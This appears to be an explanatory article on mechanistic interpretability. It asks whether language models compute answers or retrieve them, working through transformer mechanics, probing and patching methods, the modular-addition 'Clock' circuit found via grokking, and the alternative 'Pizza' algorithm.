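# Reverse-engineered algorithms inside language models, and whether they show that models compute answers instead of looking them up

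## Computing an answer, looking one up, and how to tell them apart inside a network

A language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, until the scores favour the tokens that actually came next. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network uses to produce its scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules by studying the weights and the values that pass through the network while it runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field's current form to studies of image networks, which by 2020 had grown into a programme of describing networks as interpretable features connected by understandable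 algorithms. Researchers then applied this approach to language models, and in some they have found what look like working procedures, such as adding numbers by rotating around a circle.

These findings bear on the debate over whether a language model works out its answers or only reassembles text from its training.

### The dispute

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical side its best-known phrase. Explaining the metaphor to Tech Brew (2021), the linguist Emily Bender said that the technology picks up patterns from its training data and reproduces them, "haphazardly fitting together what it's seen", and that human readers supply the meaning. People have since applied the label to models quite unlike the ones in the original paper. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a strong version of the view it opposes, in which statistics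 of which tokens occur together, surface-level syntax and similar symbolic patterns can ultimately explain a model's behaviour.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of which words followed the previous few in its training text, so after "salt and" it favours "pepper". On Kambhampati's account, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model can therefore produce a new sentence but cannot guarantee to recite an old one. Kambhampati calls this universal approximate retrieval.

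The evidence came from planning puzzles such as Blocks World, where the task is to find moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about 30% of them. Kambhampati's group then renamed the actions and objects and kept the logic the same. Ordinary planning software has no trouble with the renamed puzzles, but GPT-4's score collapsed. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, the test still makes sense, since a procedure that works on the structure of a problem should still work when the labels change. However, the collapse doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no planning procedure, because a model with a real procedure would also fail the renamed puzzles if the early steps depended on recognising familiar words.

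Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token reveals little about how it does so. As counterexamples to the view that models only look answers up, they cite circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out one behaviour. One circuit does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and gets sums right that were not in the training data. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models also memorise passages word for word, pick up n-gram statistics and exploit shallow correlations, but deny that models do only these things.

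As part of the parrot argument, Bender also claims that the text carries no meaning for the machine. That claim is separate from this disagreement, and showing that a network adds two numbers does little to support or refute it.

### Lookup and computation

A model looks up an answer when it matches the input to an answer stored during training, which doesn't work for inputs without a stored answer. It computes an answer when it works through intermediate quantities, using steps that also work for inputs whose answers were never stored. For example, a model could look up 47 + 38 by retrieving the "85" stored for that pair of numbers. Someone computing the sum on paper adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The 15 and the carried 1 are intermediate quantities, and the same steps work for any pair of numbers.

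Most people remember that 7 and 8 make 15, so pencil-and-paper addition includes several small lookups. It is still a computation, because the steps combine the remembered sums into answers that nobody had stored. Finding a memorised fragment inside a network therefore doesn't show whether the network computed its answer or looked it up.

Retrieval also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A model can retrieve something from its weights, as when it completes "The capital of France is". It can also retrieve something from its context, the text it is currently processing. If a document gives the door code as 7193 and later repeats "the door code is", the model can copy the number from the earlier passage, even though it could not have learned that code in training. Finding the right place to copy from may require its own procedure, and the circuits known as induction heads are the standard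 example.

Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is looser than lookup as just defined, because it produces outputs for new inputs by mixing stored material. A correct answer to an unfamiliar question could still come from a lucky mix, so anyone arguing that a model computed the answer has to show the steps it used.

### Why outputs are not enough

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of looking answers up. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines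 and prints the fourth line of one of them. Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could hold up its end of any hour-long conversation.

Block considers the objection that such a list is impossible. One rough estimate in the paper is 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in a capacity for sensible answers.

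McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the verdict on the machine by pointing out that an automatic process could generate the table from an intelligent program, doing all of that program's work in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and it is unclear why it should lose whatever mental states the program had. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Both disputes are about the word "intelligence". McDermott's objection still relies on the narrower point that a table of stored replies can match the answers of a program that works them out as it goes, for every question within a fixed limit. An observer therefore cannot tell from the answers alone which of the two produced them.

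One way to tell computing from lookup is to work out how large a table the lookup would need. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, which a network with billions of weights could easily hold. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10^20 entries, far more than the network has weights. Researchers who train a network themselves can also withhold some inputs, and if the network gets those right, it did not find them in an exact table. Outsiders seldom know what text was used to train a commercial model on much of the web, so they usually can't be sure an input is new to it. Kambhampati compares this problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have tested how candidates think but now mostly identifies those who have practised interview questions.

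### What a single case can establish

One well-established exception refutes the claim that no language model ever computes an answer, but it doesn't show how often models compute. A sceptic who says that models mostly retrieve, or that they retrieve when they plan, can accept a circuit for addition without changing position. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a given model uses for a given task, rather than what language models do in general.

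To refute the claim that models trained on ordinary text never compute answers, researchers have to find a computation in one of those models. Many of the best-understood networks are instead tiny transformers that researchers trained on a single arithmetic task and no English text. Finding a computation in one of these shows that the architecture and training method can produce computation, which refutes only the argument that the design doesn't allow it.

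### One prompt through a transformer

The GPT, Gemini and Claude models are all transformers. A transformer's parts are easiest to follow on a short prompt, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in". The following is an idealised version of the mechanism Beckmann and Queloz describe.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, here one per word, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers that carries some general information about the token and its position. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. The stream passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a result f(x) from the incoming vector x and adds it to the stream, so x + f(x) comes out. Earlier contributions stay in the sum, so later layers can use them.

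Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head forms a vector called a query from the current position's stream, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high total when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns these totals into weights that sum to 1, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current stream. In this way, heads at the position of "Bridge" can bring in "Golden" and "Gate" from the two positions before.

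The other kind is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position's vector separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, if the sum is large enough, adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to it. The weights can store a fact this way. For example, one neuron at "Bridge" might respond only when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are present together, and the vector it adds might stand for "in San Francisco". Several studies that Beckmann and Queloz cite found this kind of recall mainly in the MLP layers and at the position of the subject, which here is the bridge.

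At the final position, "in", a head in a later layer has a query that matches keys for locations, and it copies "San Francisco" from "Bridge". After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "San" gets the highest one. The whole process from text to scores is one forward pass. Real networks are much less tidy, because they spread each feature over many neurons and use each neuron for many features.

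The example involves only retrieval. An MLP layer retrieved a fact from the weights, and an attention head moved it to where the model used it. For the prompt "47 + 38 =", the same kinds of parts have to produce "85". They might use a stored link from this pair of numbers to its sum, or they might compute intermediate quantities that would also work for other pairs, and the logits would be the same either way.

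### One forward pass, or many with writing in between

A forward pass produces a single token. The surrounding software appends that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. A model can therefore write out intermediate results and use them in later passes, much as a person uses scrap paper.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that when a model may write as much as it needs, the loop of repeated passes is enough for universal computation, meaning that it can carry out any program a computer can run. The proof covers networks with random weights, before any training, so the power comes from the loop, and the result is not evidence of what training has put into the network.

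Some sceptics draw the line in the same place. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Kambhampati's group kept the phrase "approximate retrieval" for standard models but judged OpenAI's o1, which generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, to be "fundamentally different in nature". On one set of disguised planning puzzles, o1-preview solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also stops calling reasoning models parrots, arguing that they gain information from their own output. The disputed circuits operate within a single forward pass, where there are no written intermediate steps to read and the charge of mere retrieval is hardest to answer from the model's behaviour alone.

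### What it takes to implement an algorithm

A forward pass is a very long series of multiplications and additions that have no given meaning. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, which is a short list of meaningful steps, one needs a translation between the two and evidence that it holds at every step.

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. It divides the network into stages and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. One function translates the vectors at each stage into the algorithm's symbols, and another translates symbols back into vectors. Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Given 2, 3 and 4, the network and the algorithm should both output 9. The vectors after the first stage should translate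 to 5. If those vectors are replaced with the vectors that stand for 5, the rest of the network should still output 9.

Palumbo and colleagues require both the match and the replacement to hold in two forms. In one, each step of the algorithm starts from what the network produced at the previous stage. In the other, the algorithm runs from the beginning on its own results, so small errors can accumulate. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, for inputs from a stated distribution, so the claim covers only that kind of input. By their reading, the best-known study of a network that does modular addition tested the steps one by one but not cumulatively.

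Their own case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "this or that" over at most five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of the test formulas. The first layer parses the formula by gathering the two halves of each clause at the position of the second half. The second layer checks the formula against possible assignments of true and false to the variables. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so this brute-force method is good enough, although computer scientists know far more efficient ones. It still counts as computation because it handles formulas that were not in the training data. Palumbo and colleagues regard their conditions as necessary and possibly not sufficient, and more than one algorithm can sometimes pass the same checks.

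### Ablation, patching and probes

Three techniques supply most of the evidence, and the imaginary three-digit adder can illustrate each of them.

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value such as its average over many inputs, to see what depends on it. Suppose researchers think one attention head carries c to the final position. If they are right, then with that head's output fixed at its average, the network should give the same answer to 2, 3, 4 as to 2, 3, 9, while changes to a and b should still affect the answer. If every answer turns to nonsense instead, the researchers learn that the head matters but learn very little about what it does.

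Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run into another. When the adder runs on 2, 3, 4, s is 5, and when it runs on 6, 1, 2, s is 7. Both runs give 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying only the values that supposedly carry s from the second run into the first will change the answer to 7 + 4, or 11. If the network instead looked up complete answers by their complete inputs, there would be no reason to expect 11. The copy has to be narrow because copying everything would give the second run's answer.

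A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal values. For the adder, they would record the vectors after the first stage on thousands of inputs, label each with its a + b, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight and adds the results. Even if the probe can predict s accurately from the vector, the network may not use s. It may not even have computed s, because a linear probe can add a and b itself if the vector holds them separately. Barez and colleagues describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information inside networks, and they warn that conclusions drawn from the presence of this information still need careful thought.

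A game-playing network shows how probes and interventions work together. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. The model learned to give legal moves, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had kept out of training. Nonlinear probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal values, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but linear probes could not. Li and colleagues then altered the internal values so that a disc changed colour, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that linear probes do succeed if they label discs as "mine" and "yours" for the player to move, instead of black and white. They also found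 that the model relied less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, and suspected that simpler rules of thumb take over when few squares remain.

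## A one-layer network that adds by rotation

In modular addition, the clock-style arithmetic mentioned earlier, totals wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed number called the modulus. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out from the weights and internal values how one of them gets its answers. The network learned only arithmetic, but it is an unusually useful case because it first memorised answers and later computed them.

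### The task and the network

The network reads three tokens: a whole number a from 0 to 112, a second number b from the same range, and an equals sign. At the equals sign, it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

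There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training pairs, and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight therefore stays large only if training keeps pushing it up.

With these layer sizes, the network has about 227,000 weights, or roughly 18 for every possible pair, which is plenty to store a table of all the answers. But after about 10,000 epochs it gets nearly all the unseen pairs right, so it can't be relying only on an exact table of the training pairs. A table that ignored the order of the two numbers could answer 5 + 3 from a stored 3 + 5, but with 30% of the pairs in training, it would cover only about 30% of the unseen pairs.

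### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is 2π/113 radians, or about 3.2 degrees. Adding b then means starting at a's position and rotating by b's angle. If the total reaches 113 or more, the rotation wraps around to the right number without an extra step.

The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers an angle of w = 2πk/113, which is k times the basic angle. The network represents a position on a circle by its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together are called a Fourier feature. The feature repeats every 113/k steps, which is its period. For k = 14 the period is just over 8, so numbers that differ by 8 have almost the same position on that circle.

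The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
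   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
   This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds these scores over all its frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The paper's description of the algorithm misprints the first product in the cosine identity as cos(wa)cos(wa). The correct version, given above, appears later in the paper.

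A modulus of 7 is small enough to follow by hand. Take 3 + 5, which should give 1. At frequency 1 each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. The network can now score all seven candidates:

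| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, 1.00, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, still score 0.62. For frequency 2, the closest wrong answers are 4 and 5. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer 2.00 and the best wrong answer 0.40.

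With a modulus of 113, some wrong answers score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is far below the right answer's. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. Adding scores from more frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

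The embedding is a small table that stores a position on each circle for each of the 113 numbers. It has no entries for pairs, so the network has to compute the sum. The network computes the angle of a + b as an intermediate quantity, using the same steps for pairs that were not in the training data.

### The evidence that the network does this

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence. Several of the results are changes in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. It is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, and 4.73 when the network gives all 113 answers the same probability.

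The first line of evidence is that the network's internal values repeat at regular intervals. A Fourier transform splits any list of numbers into waves, and for a list of 113 numbers there are 56 different frequencies. Only six have any real strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network use only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The attention patterns and the neurons' outputs also rise and fall in regular waves as a and b change. These patterns fit the algorithm but don't show that the network uses the waves to add.

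The second line of evidence comes from the output weights, which turn the 512 neuron values into 113 logits. These weights respond almost entirely to ten directions (weighted combinations of neurons), two for each key frequency, a cosine and a sine. An approximation built from these directions differs from the true weights by less than 0.55%. Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP layer's output along each direction and found the cosine or sine of w(a + b), as the second step of the algorithm requires. That cosine or sine accounted for 93% to 98% of the output's variance across input pairs. They then approximated the logits as a sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, adjusting only the strength of each. With just those five adjustable numbers, the formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits across all inputs.

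The third line of evidence comes from single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency, and products of two of them, accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The neurons also connect to the logits at their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost only through the cosine and sine of that frequency. The MLP layer therefore handles the five circles mostly in separate groups of neurons.

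The fourth line of evidence is a set of interventions, in which Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation or replaced them with what the algorithm predicts:

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^−7 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons' outputs | 0.6 × 10^−7 |
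| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10^−7 |
| Keep only the ten key directions of the MLP output | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| Remove the ten key directions of the MLP output | 5.27 |

Without the ten key directions, the network does worse than uniform guessing. Some collapse was expected, because the output weights respond to little else. The replacement tests are more convincing because the network performs as well or better when formulas stand in for the real neurons. The improvements are in confidence rather than accuracy, since the network already got nearly every sum right. They suggest that whatever lies outside the algorithm is mostly noise. Palumbo and colleagues noted, though, that these tests check each step separately.

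The finding held up in other training runs. Four more networks with different random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. By their tests, every network that had trained with weight decay and could handle unseen pairs used some version of the algorithm, although other researchers later found a different procedure, nicknamed Pizza, in similar networks.

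More recent work has found the same kind of structure in other networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97 and found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's embedding, compared with about 75% in networks without attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on sums presented as pictures. The generator also represented the numbers as waves and combined them with trigonometric identities. The solution therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the transformer design.

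### From stored answers to computed ones

By about epoch 1,400 the network had memorised its training pairs, but it still failed on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply only around epoch 10,000. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delay in 2022 and named it grokking. Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to make no useful progress for thousands of epochs and then suddenly learn to add.

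Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it during the delay, using two measurements. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key-frequency waves in the logits are kept. If it is low, the rotation algorithm can produce the answers on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do them little damage, but it ruins answers computed by rotation.

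| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still answers its training pairs correctly, but it gradually relies less on stored answers and more on rotation. This change barely shows in its outputs, and the network still fails on unseen pairs because what it memorised adds noise to their logits. When Nanda and colleagues filtered out everything but the key frequencies, accuracy improved well before it did without filtering. The rotation algorithm shows up in the ordinary test results only during cleanup, when the memorised part disappears. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) applied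 the same kind of filtering to a transformer with a modulus of 197 and found that the filtered accuracies followed the onset of grokking there too.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay drives the switch. A table needs more weight for every pair it stores, whereas the rotation algorithm costs the same however many pairs there are. Once the network can do both, weight decay favours the cheaper one. Their other experiments fit this explanation:

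- Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, the networks never got past memorizing.
- With 60% or more of the pairs in training, they learned to add without any delay. With 10% or 20%, they had not learned to add after 40,000 epochs.
- With a modulus of 53, there are so few pairs that a table is cheap, and the networks needed five times as much weight decay before they learned to add.

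Grokking also depends on seeing the same examples repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition, using new random sums at every step, its results on training and test sums improved together. A network can therefore learn to compute without memorizing first. When they limited training to 700 sums, the test results again improved later than the training results.

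A network can also go on storing some answers while computing others, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained a small network without attention, gave 10% of its training pairs random answers, and varied only the amount of weight decay. No rule predicts a random answer, so the network could reproduce one only by storing it. With no weight decay, the network memorised all its training pairs, including the false ones, and failed on every unseen pair. With a little (0.0001), it reproduced nearly all the false answers and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right, so it must have been storing some answers and computing others. With five times as much, it still added correctly but no longer reproduced the false answers. With ten times as much, it failed to learn the task.

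### How training picks the frequencies

Several papers from 2026 address why training finds solutions that use waves, mostly for networks with one hidden layer and no attention, where the mathematics is easier.

Wang and colleagues start from the training data. If a goes up by 1, the right answer for every b also goes up by 1, wrapping around at the end, so changing a shifts the whole list of answers. A wave shifted in this way keeps its frequency and differs only in where it starts. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are small, the main forces on them during training are built from these shifts, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. Earlier theories assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues derive this from the task.

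He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why a neuron ends up with only one frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. At each frequency, the input weights have a strength α and the output weights a strength β. The two sets of weights may also be out of step by some angle D. Early in training, with modulus p, the strengths grow at roughly these rates:

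dα/dt = 2pαβ cos(D)
dβ/dt = pα² cos(D)

The strengths grow fastest when they are already large and D is close to zero, and training also pulls D towards zero. A frequency that starts with a small advantage therefore pulls further ahead until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. In their network of 512 neurons with a modulus of 23, each of the 11 possible frequencies dominated at least one neuron. The lottery explains why different training runs of the transformer end up with different frequencies, but it doesn't by itself explain why the transformer keeps so few of them.

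Weight decay also determines which neurons survive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero because none of their frequencies grew fast enough to overcome the decay. Most of the few that grew were dominated by a single frequency.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why the network keeps changing after it gets every training pair right. Weight decay always pulls the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error remains. For a network with one hidden layer, the share of each frequency's contribution that stays missing is about 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how easily the network can adjust its output at that frequency. The missing share is largest for the frequencies that the network represents worst, and the error makes those frequencies grow.

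This theory predicts that the delay before grokking is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay, so doubling either should halve the delay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a grid of 7,560 small networks and in another of 1,890 one-layer transformers, although the proofs don't cover transformers. They also note that some simpler models show the same timing without developing any new features, so the timing alone can't confirm their explanation.

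### When the structure appears

The restricted and excluded losses show the algorithm taking over between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, but parts of it may be present earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 97, and stopped training once they had memorised their training pairs, when they still got 0% of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop read off each neuron's strongest frequency and where its waves started, then built a new network with perfect waves in place of the real weights. The new networks got about 85% of the unseen pairs right.

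Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels corrupted. These never learned to add and finished with 0.40% accuracy on unseen pairs, but the networks rebuilt from their waves reached 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. This may overstate the result, because rebuilding supplies part of the algorithm by giving every neuron perfect waves of equal strength and discarding everything else. Rebuilding doesn't supply the whole algorithm, since the same procedure applied to random weights gives only chance accuracy. The memorizing networks evidently contain the right frequencies and starting points but don't use them well enough to add.

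Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a test with less of the answer built in. At various points in training, they kept the hidden layer fixed and fitted new output weights to it, using only the training pairs. In all 20 of their runs with a modulus of 31, the refitted version first reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500, while the networks themselves reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Throughout that period, the networks made no mistakes on their training pairs, and their training loss varied by less than 8%. The hidden layer was therefore good enough for addition well before the network's own output weights made full use of it. In one-layer transformers with moduli of 89 and 113, however, the refitted version lagged behind the network.

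Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how far a network's neurons agree on one pattern in tasks such as modular multiplication. The agreement often appeared before grokking, but so did memorization, which preceded grokking in all 179 runs that grokked. The paper withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version, that such agreement causes grokking. Anything that happens early in training will come before grokking, so an early signal isn't necessarily a sign of the algorithm. The tests by Swaroop and by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan are less open to this objection because they check whether the early structure can produce correct answers for unseen pairs.

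### How the neurons multiply

The second step of the algorithm multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. This is hard for a neuron, which can only add its inputs with fixed weights and then apply ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present in the neurons' outputs by fitting formulas to those outputs, but they didn't derive the products from the weights.

Attention does some of the multiplying, because a head's attention weights and the values they multiply can both depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads compute products this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two mainly strengthen the existing waves. The MLP layer therefore seems to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

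He and colleagues give a partial answer for networks without attention. Suppose a neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. If u is a wave in a and v is a wave in b, the neuron produces (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², and the middle term is the product the algorithm needs. The other two terms are errors that push the network towards the answers a + a and b + b. Each neuron also produces further errors that depend on where its wave starts. When the starting points are spread evenly around the circle, these further errors cancel across the neurons, which He and colleagues liken to a majority vote.

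The errors from u² and v² don't cancel, but they are too small to change the answer. If every frequency is equally represented, the right answer to 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, which is 1, scores 2.5 on a suitable scale. The candidates 6 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5) score 0.75, and the rest score −1.

ReLU can replace the square because it equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The half-input terms cancel across the neurons, and the absolute value, like the square, is the same for an input and its negative. He et al. tested this by replacing ReLU in a trained network without retraining it. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. Accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing among 23 answers, when the replacement was the plain input or its cube, which keep the input's sign.

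Their proof relies on squaring and on an even spread of all the frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has ReLU neurons and attention, and uses only five frequencies. In 2023 no one had explained how its MLP layer computes the products. Other researchers later worked out an account.

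## Two different algorithms for the same sum

All of Nanda and colleagues' networks that learned to add seemed to do it by rotation. Later the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change in design produces networks that add just as accurately but seem to use a different algorithm. The paper calls the rotation algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Other researchers have since argued that the two are the same procedure.

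### Averaging two points instead of adding two angles

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and trained their networks on 80% of them. The networks had the same layers and width, 128, as Nanda and colleagues' network. One network had ordinary attention. In another, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so that each head adds what it reads from the two numbers with equal weight. Both networks learned to answer unseen pairs, and both placed the numbers on circles.

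On each circle, the Clock multiplies the coordinates of a and b to find the point at the angle of a + b. Its logit for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza instead averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them, usually somewhere inside the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)
(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

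Both contain w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each of the 59 answers has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

To find the right pair of slices, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. This gives the full angle of the sum whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. The logit for c is then

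|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can help with. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons supply easily. Zhong and colleagues mostly confirmed the doubling by running the MLP layer on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later examined how the neurons carry out the doubling.

### Where the Pizza is weak

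The Pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, although the three pairs have different sums. The centre touches every slice, so it gives no information about the answer. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

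Take 5 + 2 with a modulus of 7, which should give 0. At frequency 1, the two numbers are 154.3 degrees apart, and the factor is only 0.22. At frequency 2, they are 51.4 degrees apart, and the factor is 0.90. The Pizza's scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.81 | −0.20 |
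| Total | 1.12 | −0.06 | −0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.86 | −0.06 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by just 0.08, which a little noise could erase. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 0.76.

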